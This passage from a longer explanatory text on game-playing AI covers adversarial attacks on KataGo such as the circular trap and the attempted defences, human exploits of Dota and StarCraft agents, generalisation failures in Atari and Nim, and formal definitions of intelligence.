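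The knowledge gap is also hard to close. The probes and the concept search could find only concepts that correspond to a weighted sum of activations, and AlphaZero may store others in more complicated ways. Even a concept that people can learn may be of little use without calculation. In the bishop puzzle, "provoke the pawn first" is easy to remember, but a player must still calculate the queen sacrifice to know whether the detour is worthwhile.

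## Weaknesses that opponents can exploit

An American amateur beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games by steering it into a kind of position that it evaluates incorrectly. Shin Jin-seo, a much stronger player, needed a two-stone head start to beat it. Strength and resistance to exploitation therefore need separate measures.

### Exploitability and average strength

*Exploitability*, which came up earlier as a measure for poker, compares a strategy's result against its worst opponent with the result of perfect play. In a two-player zero-sum game, let V(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against an opponent's policy σ, and let v\* be the average result when both sides play perfectly. Then

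exploitability(π) = v\* − min V(π, σ)

where the minimum is over all possible opponents σ. A Nash equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

Suppose the members of a rock-paper-scissors club play rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Strategy | Average against the club | Average against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
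| Always paper | 0.7 | −1 | 1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −0.7 | −1 | 1 |

"Always paper" would have a rating about 300 Elo points above the other members, but it loses every game to "always scissors", which does terribly against the rest.

Trained agents of similar strength can also differ greatly in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for a two-player card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when they faced an opponent trained to beat them. The measurement is rough because it used only one training run per agent.

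In Go, nobody can compute the best possible opponent for an agent, but any opponent that beats the agent sets a minimum for the agent's exploitability. If an opponent wins 97% of its games and loses 3%, with each side playing black equally often, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

Go has no element of chance, so an opponent who can cause the same losing mistake every time can win every game. Almost any imperfect program is therefore highly exploitable in theory. In practice, the seriousness of the weakness depends on how hard the mistake is to find and whether a weak player can use it.

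### An adversary trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, which they call an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. Its training loop was much like KataGo's own, with two main changes.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. The adversary could therefore choose moves that would fail against a good reply, as long as KataGo was unlikely to find that reply.

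The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it first trained against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, the researchers gradually gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people then remove stones that are certain to be captured. The computer rules that KataGo used leave such stones on the board, and an area that contains them counts for neither player. The adversary scattered such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before capturing them. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins reveal little about how well KataGo understands Go, and the researchers blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing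 too early.

Repeating the attack produced a second adversary, which used a different strategy that works under any scoring rules. This adversary ran 600 search simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but too slowly to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

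Training the adversary took as much computing as a single graphics chip does in 2,223 days, which was 10% to 14% of what KataGo's training had used, depending on the estimate. The adversary still lost to human amateurs, because it had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play Go well.

### The circular trap

The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which is usually easy, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, often dozens of stones. KataGo's value function typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

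Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and the amateur who won 14 games, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

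Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the research team explains that even 3.5% is remarkable because the adversary loses to weak amateurs, while a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,250, within the top 250 in the world. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art with circular attacks.

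### Why the networks misjudge circular groups

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave the leading explanation in the same discussion. It starts with *liberties*, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group with no liberties left is captured, so a program needs to know roughly how many each group has.

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, which means that in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone travels one step per layer. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing totals along a chain of stones. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from the east and adds one liberty passes four to the west.

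Counting a Go group's liberties by moving from stone to stone works when the group has ends, because the count stops there. In a ring, the count can keep going round and include the same liberties again. If the ring has six liberties and the count goes round twice, the total is 12, and a group in serious danger looks safe. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure that explores a network of paths but forget to record which places it has already visited.

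A correct method would have to keep that record, which is harder to learn, and ordinary training games rarely require it. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method almost always gives the right answer.

Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the error usually disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke the circle. The network processed the two positions similarly up to layer 25, but very differently in a few parts of layer 26. These results show that the ring itself causes the mistake, but they don't show exactly what the network is counting. Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

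A later comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero's network, recommends studying eyes instead of liberties. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes can never be captured. If a network counts one eye twice while going around a ring of stones, it will treat the group as permanently safe. This error fits KataGo's extreme confidence better than miscounting liberties does.

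### Three attempts to fix it

If circular groups are too rare in training, adding more of them should help. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups and later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it began winning again, taking 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

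Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they repeated a training cycle nine times: KataGo trained until it could beat the current adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the new KataGo. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, the type of network that language models use. In a transformer, any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer, which might make a ring easier to recognise.

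The table shows how well new attacks worked against each defence. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with the computation used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
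| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Circular, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, exploits Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat a position. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information it needs to avoid the mistake.

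The defences helped. After each round of training against a new adversary, KataGo with a moderate amount of search beat that adversary in more than 95% of games. The separately trained attack won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings rather than a general rule. Each new attack changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against every version by capturing the inner group in time.

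The arms race also weakened the network in ordinary play, where the final version lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo network. Finding attacks was slow and used 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

The transformer result weakens Wu's explanation, since a network without the step-by-step message passing lost to the same tactic. However, it had trained for only 563 chip-days and played at about top-human level, and the attack on it used more than four times as much computation as the network itself. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a mixed design that handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still made mistakes. The rarity of rings in self-play, the other half of Wu's explanation, remains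 a likely cause in all these cases.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has become much stronger since Tseng and colleagues attacked its May 2024 network. Its training site announced a larger, very strong network in April 2026. The project also released transformer networks that year, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. AI Sensei sells analysis based on these networks, and its announcement gives no results for circular groups.

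The weakness may remain despite these improvements. The ratings on KataGo's site come from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the weakness and so never exploit it. The site's announcements don't mention any test against a newly trained adversary. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among what Go programs struggle with.

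The best-supported view is that current KataGo networks resist the original attack and probably make new ones harder to find, but a determined attacker could still succeed. The evidence that an attacker could succeed is now more than two years old. Shin's wins in 2026 don't add to it, because he protected his two-stone lead by avoiding complicated fights.

Other researchers are looking for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. Reducing the computation needed to find attacks would also help defenders, since the search for attacks was the slowest part of the arms race.

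### Players who beat the Dota and StarCraft agents

In video games, people found weaknesses without training an adversary. Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built an agent for one-on-one Dota 2. The agent beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in August 2017. OpenAI then let people at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means.

OpenAI described three methods that worked against the agent. In one, the player repeatedly lured the agent's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase just after they appeared. Several dozen ended up following the player around the map instead of defending, and the agent eventually lost its tower. In the second, players bought two cheap items that made them faster than the agent at the start and used the advantage to get an early kill. In the third, players relied on skill alone, landing several difficult attacks in a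 row in the opening moments.

Only the first two look like blind spots. The agent had learned by playing against itself, and its copies had no reason to lead soldiers in circles. An earlier version had lost a game to a professional who bought an unusual item, and OpenAI responded by adding that item to the agent's training.

OpenAI Five was harder to beat. In the public Arena, 13 of its 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten it. It lost only about 0.6% of its games overall, so even two consecutive wins by one team would be rare, though the best teams would win more often than average. One team reportedly won ten in a row, which would be strong evidence of a reliable counter-strategy.

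Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat AlphaStar in a live game in January 2019 by exploiting a weakness in how it defended its base. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few units to the edge of the base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army back to defend, and the transport left before the army arrived. Leaving a few units at home would have stopped this. Komincz used the time to build a stronger army for his winning attack.

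Each of his five earlier losses had been to a different agent from DeepMind's league, so he could not use what he learned about one agent against the next. The final AlphaStar agents lost 29 ranked games, but it isn't clear how many of those losses came from a repeatable weakness rather than ordinary good play by opponents. The public has never had a long period to study these agents.

### Do people have the same blind spots?

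Humans make predictable mistakes too, so it may be unfair to count these failures against the programs. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Anyone could train a program to beat the simulator by querying it millions of times. The participant doubts that using this program against Carlsen would count as beating him.

This is a reasonable objection to saying that Pelrine is better than KataGo at Go, but it is less convincing as a defence of KataGo, because a human champion can adapt. Another participant says that if a computer refuted one of Carlsen's favourite openings, Carlsen would probably have a reply ready. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same trick can keep beating it.

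A person can adjust quickly. After losing one game to KataGo, Shin changed his plan and won the next. Many top players would probably notice after only one or two losses that an opponent was surrounding their rings.

Human players don't always solve a problem they notice. Libratus's opponents, for example, never found a reliable answer to its overbets. A person who could not learn between games might be as exploitable as KataGo, but nobody has tested this.

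Tseng and colleagues offer a fairer comparison that doesn't depend on learning. They call a program *human-robust* if at no point in its games could a person of ordinary skill take over and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows everything chooses when the person takes over, but the person isn't told what will happen next. By this standard, an ordinary loss to a stronger program doesn't count against KataGo, since an amateur would not have done better, but the ring does, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the inner group almost every time.

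People may also help hide a program's mistakes by trusting it too much. 羊城晚报 notes that when KataGo leaves an endangered group alone, human opponents tend to assume it has a reply prepared, so they avoid the fight. This may partly explain why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring in about three years of public use.

### How much Ataraxos's results prove

Ataraxos also plays a fixed strategy, yet Pim Niemeijer won only one of the 20 games in which he could look for its weaknesses. Vincent de Boer told Sokota and colleagues that Niemeijer's freedom to adapt was a large handicap for the agent. The Barrage version won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion.

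This is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness an expert can easily find, but much weaker evidence that it has none at all. KataGo would probably have passed a similar test before anyone knew about the ring. A trained adversary can play far more games than any person, try moves that no expert would consider, and use the agent's network to predict its moves. Niemeijer could do none of this, and luck in Stratego makes it hard to tell from a few games whether an idea works.

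Ataraxos may be less exploitable than KataGo because it is trained toward an equilibrium and its random choices make it harder to lure into a particular position. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods like DeepNash's might discover tricks such as the ring during training and remove them.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker with DeepNash's method. The researchers trained opponents specifically to beat Solly in a small three-player version of the game. These opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Training made Solly much harder to exploit, but it remained exploitable, and a better-trained opponent might have won more.

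## What happens when the rules or the game change

The rings that defeat KataGo are legal positions in the game it trained on. A new rule or a new game takes an agent further from its training. Whether it copes depends on what kind of generality it has, and people use "general" for three different properties:

- *Generalisation within a game*: a trained network plays well in new situations under the same rules.
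- *Transfer*: a trained network plays well, or learns faster, when the rules change or the game is a different one.
- *A reusable learning method*: people can run the same algorithm on another game and get another strong agent.

AlphaZero can be called general without reservation only in the sense that its method is reusable. Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game, and the chess network could not process a shogi board, which has more squares. The techniques behind Ataraxos are reusable in the same way and produced separate agents for four games.

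AlphaZero-type networks do generalise within a game, since most chess positions after the opening are new, but they handle some positions badly. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding it. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows, so its results in ordinary matches are weak evidence of whether it is also an expert.

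### Atari games with small changes

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained two agents on ordinary Breakout and then tested them on altered versions with no further training. One used A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other was their own Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when the ball touches a brick, and uses them to plan.

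| Version of Breakout | A3C, given the image | A3C, also given object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The table doesn't show how far A3C's score fell, because it omits A3C's score on standard Breakout. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount for Atari agents, so it may never have played standard Breakout well.

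Another of their tests is more convincing, because both agents trained until they stopped improving. In training, the bricks were arranged randomly, and hitting one earned a point if it was any of six colours and lost a point if it was either of two others. The test put all the bricks that earned points on one side. An agent that had learned what the colours meant would aim for that side, and the Schema Network did, averaging 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged 1.6 points with object labels and −3.8 without them.

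The best-known argument about altered games concerns *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, lists other goals a player could pursue, such as getting the lowest possible score, barely beating a friend, or touching every floe exactly once. People can switch to any of these with little or no practice. Lake and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that a new goal or even new colours would ruin the play of DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, unless it was retrained.

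DQN played *Frostbite* for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. Later variants of DQN reached 96% of the professional's score. Two of the researchers who made this comparison watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes.

One objection is that people already know about ice, water and jumping, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues accept this and say it is their point, since people bring knowledge from earlier tasks to each new one. The comparison of goals is also unfair because a person can be told the new goal in a sentence, while DQN learns only from the score and has no input for instructions.

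Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a milder version of the prediction. They kept the goals but made the games easier by changing values in memory while the games ran. In their version of *Frostbite*, the ice floes lie still in a line, and in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars have stopped. The agents had trained on the usual 200 million frames. Every type of agent did significantly worse across about 30 altered versions of 17 games.

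Agents can play worse when a game is made easier. In *Pong*, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height. Agents learned to use this cue. When the opponent instead stands still after returning the ball, the cue is wrong and the agents play worse, although the ball moves as before.

For comparison, 128 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and an altered version. They adapted far better than the agents. But Blüml and colleagues chose versions for this study on which most agents had already done badly, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection of changes. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network than most of the others, still averaged above expert human level on the altered games.

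### How OpenAI Five survived updates to Dota 2

OpenAI Five had to deal with rule changes that nobody had designed as a test. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released three major versions during the agent's training, with new items, abilities and changes to the map. OpenAI's developers also kept changing what the network could observe and do. To avoid starting again each time, they modified the trained network and continued training, a process Berner and colleagues call *surgery*. They did this successfully more than 20 times in ten months, but also had many failures.

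The aim was for the modified network to play exactly as before until further training changed it. Suppose part of the network calculates

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂

and the developers add a new input, x₃, for example the time until a bonus appears on the map. The new formula is

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0 × x₃

The output stays the same whatever x₃ is, and training can change the zero to another value if the information proves useful. This trick didn't work when the developers doubled the network's memory, because new memory units that all started at zero would have stayed identical. They instead used random numbers small enough not to harm the agent's play.

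New actions needed more care. When the developers first let the network decide when to buy back a dead hero, it made worse choices than the hand-written rule. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buybacks, and its skill dropped. The developers solved this by allowing the new action in a small share of training games at first and slowly raising it to 100%. New versions of Dota 2 often caused less trouble, since the old policy played well enough to adjust. OpenAI switched to the latest version only eight days before the match against OG.

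OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in two months. Repeating that run after each of 20 surgeries would have taken 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, whereas the project used ten months and roughly 800 petaflop/s-days. This comparison overstates the savings from surgery, because the developers would have made fewer changes if each had required two months of training.

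The agent that had undergone surgery ended up much weaker than one trained from scratch, which was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Old habits or the many experiments with its training settings may have held the original agent back. People worked out how to modify the network, and it played an enormous number of further games after each change, so surgery isn't evidence that a network can handle new rules unaided.

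### Nim, a simple game that is hard to learn

A reusable learning method also has limits, and Nim is the clearest case. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A short rule gives perfect play. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
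|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Odd (1) or even (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the *nim-sum*, here 010 in binary, or 2. The player to move wins by making every column even. Only the twos column is odd, so the player has to change that digit in one heap. Changing it would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and players can't add counters, so the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1.

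The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0. Any move the opponent makes changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the columns even again. The empty board also has a nim-sum of 0, so the first player takes the last counter.

Nim matters because it represents a whole class of games, called *impartial games*, in which both players have the same moves available in every position. Chess is not impartial, because each player moves only their own pieces. A theorem from the 1930s shows that if the player who makes the last move wins, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

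Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The seven-heap board, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 counters, has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess. Yet after training, the policy network's choices on this board were hardly better than random, and the value network was right about who was winning only about half the time.

With five heaps the value network was right about 90% of the time, but a network that always predicted a win would have done as well, because the player to move is losing in only 384 of the 3,840 positions. The policy is more informative. From the five-heap starting position it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, however, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, and the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. The search ran more than four million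 simulations and tried the winning move in about nine of them. The agent seemed to have learned to play five-heap Nim well from the starting position, but not to find the winning move in every position.

### Why self-play has trouble with parity

A column's *parity* is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard to learn gradually because part of a column gives no hint of the parity of the whole. If a player can see heaps of 3 and 4 but not a third heap of 0 to 7 counters, the position is lost for the player to move only if the hidden heap is 7, which is one possibility in eight. The proportion is the same for any two visible heaps of up to 7, so seeing all but one of the heaps gives no hint about who is winning. In Go, by contrast, a player who can see most of the board usually has a good idea of who is ahead, and a network can improve by learning one pattern after another.

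Self-play adds errors to the training data. The program labels a position as winning if the player to move went on to win, but when both players are beginners, the result often depends on later mistakes. In chess, many wrong labels can average out and leave a useful tendency. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), also by Zhou and Riis, reports that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network able only to guess the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

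Together, the two problems can stop AlphaZero's training loop, in which the network and the search improve each other. If the network's predictions start out as guesses and never improve, the search can solve only positions near the end of the game.

Chess contains parity problems too, but search usually overcomes them. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position with a few pawns that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its search found the winning move after looking at only a few positions.

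In one control, they also replaced the networks with lookup tables, as in the noughts and crosses example, and the policy's accuracy on five heaps roughly doubled. This suggests that the networks were the problem, although the tables gave no real advantage in predicting the winner. In a second control, they changed the rules so that each player owned some of the heaps, and the agent learned to play well within ten rounds of training. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best strategy in the changed game is to take one counter at a time from one's own heaps. The change therefore removed nearly all of the difficulty along with the parity.

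The experiment was also small. If each of the 500 or so training rounds used 100 games, the agent played about 50,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style methods can't master Nim, and they didn't test many network designs.

### Later work on Nim

A network can represent the rule even if self-play doesn't find it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a network's weights from the known rule, without training. That network is correct in all 512 positions of Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters.

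*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and strict limits on their weights can't play perfectly on boards of every size if they are given only the current position. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, so the proof doesn't explain the failed training runs, but it suggests what extra help might be useful.

One way to help the network is to show it the previous position as well. This doesn't change which move is best, but it can make that move much easier to calculate. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, 101 has become 010, so all three digits have changed. The player only has to change the same three digits in another heap, which turns the 4 (100) into a 3 (011). The player doesn't have to calculate the nim-sum of the whole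 board, however many heaps it has.

Another solution is to read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the total goes from 3 to 7 to 2. A very simple network can do each step, but the number of steps grows with the number of heaps.

Riis tested the two-position idea on boards of 20 heaps. After training on a million examples, a network that saw both positions learned to restore the balance, while one that saw only the current position mostly failed. Both networks were given the correct answers during training, and Riis leaves open whether an agent could discover the method through self-play.

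### Agents trained on many tasks

All the agents so far trained on one game, so their training did little to reward learning anything that would still hold in another. DeepMind instead trained agents on many games in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, describes agents that each played about 700,000 different games in training. Unlike DQN, they received the goal as part of their input. The final agents earned at least some reward in almost every test task that a person could do, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on.

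A later version, the Adaptive Agent, also had to work out hidden rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to find out which ones. It got several attempts at each task. Its weights did not change during the test, so it learned by trying combinations and remembering the results from one attempt to the next. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) reports that the agent improved about as quickly as people did, within a few attempts. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

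The XLand results are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce agents that transfer to new tasks, not only specialists. But all XLand tasks share the same physics, controls and kinds of goal, so going to an unseen task is more like going from Breakout to an altered Breakout than from Breakout to chess. Being good at a wide range of fairly simple tasks is also different from beating the best human at one hard game.

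NitroGen, which Nvidia and several universities released in December 2025, covers a much wider range of games. Its developers collected 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 commercial games and trained one network to imitate the players' button presses. On games outside this collection, it did up to 52% better than a network trained from scratch, a relative gain that would raise a success rate of 40% to 61%. This shows that experience of many games can help with a new one, but because NitroGen learned by imitation, it does not show that self-play would produce the same benefit.

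### What decides whether skill transfers

How large a change seems to a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will cope with it. Moving the paddle by a few pixels was enough to make A3C fail, while OpenAI Five coped with new versions of Dota 2 that rewrote parts of the game. Much of this difference arose because OpenAI Five, unlike A3C, could train further after each change. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength, items and line-ups throughout training, which may have helped by preventing the agent from relying on any one setup.

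An agent is likely to fail when a change breaks something its policy depends on. During training on *Pong*, the opponent's paddle was as good a cue as the ball, so the agent had no reason to prefer the ball. Varied training removes such shortcuts because a cue that works in only some of the tasks is no longer reliable. The Adaptive Agent results support this most directly, since a richer set of tasks improved adaptation.

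The architecture matters as well. The Schema Network handled the altered versions of Breakout after training on only one version, because it represented objects and causes from the start. But its designers had to know that objects and causes mattered, and they gave it the objects already identified. In Nim, variety alone may not be enough, since the seven-heap agent could meet a great many positions under an unchanging rule and still did not find that rule.

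For most games, then, the variety of training tasks seems to be the most important factor, and also the one most lacking in the training of the strongest game agents. AlphaZero only ever trained for chess under a single set of rules.

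## Whether mastery of a game is evidence of general intelligence

People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it superbly must be good at learning in general. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference relies on how people acquire skills. A program can reach the same strength in other ways, such as by following a solution that engineers worked out and wrote down. AlphaZero is a harder case than Deep Blue because it learned its chess. Whether mastery of a game is evidence of general intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means.

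### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter compared dozens of definitions by psychologists. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

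Suppose there are only two environments, a button-pressing task that takes 5 bits to describe and a board game that takes 20. A specialist that gets a perfect reward of 1 in the game and nothing on the button-pressing task scores 1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. A crude learner that gets 0.8 on the button-pressing task and nothing in the game scores 0.8 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.025, more than 26,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

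AlphaZero's trained chess network would do as badly as Deep Blue, for the same reason. Its learning algorithm would do better, since it can master several games, but most environments in the sum don't come with rules it can practice with. MuZero would probably score higher still, because it needs to be given fewer of the rules.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very high, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

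### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet thinks a single scale for all possible tasks is a mistake, and that tests of general AI should use tasks that matter to people. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

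*Priors* are the useful information about the task that a system starts with, and *experience* is the useful information it gains in training. *Generalisation difficulty* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the test requires something that training did not already settle. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.3. One needs 0.2 of experience, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.5/(0.3 + 0.2) = 1. The other needs 4.7, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.3 + 4.7) = 0.1.

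Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces. AlphaZero's trained chess network is a skill program, so it gets no intelligence score, however well it plays. His measure scores the learning algorithm, which had a lot of built-in help and practised on the same game it later played in matches.

Taken literally, Chollet's formula gives AlphaZero a low score because AlphaZero starts with nearly all the information needed for perfect play: the rules of chess and a search procedure. A very short program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end, and the formula counts a program's length but not its running time. AlphaZero's priors are therefore close to the maximum of 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, and the 44 million practice games hardly matter. Chollet treats the amount of computation as a separate question. His informal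 definition, which compares how much practice different learners need, is more useful here than the equation.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence but not as a full definition. Chollet also created a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test his idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle.

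### Performance and breadth

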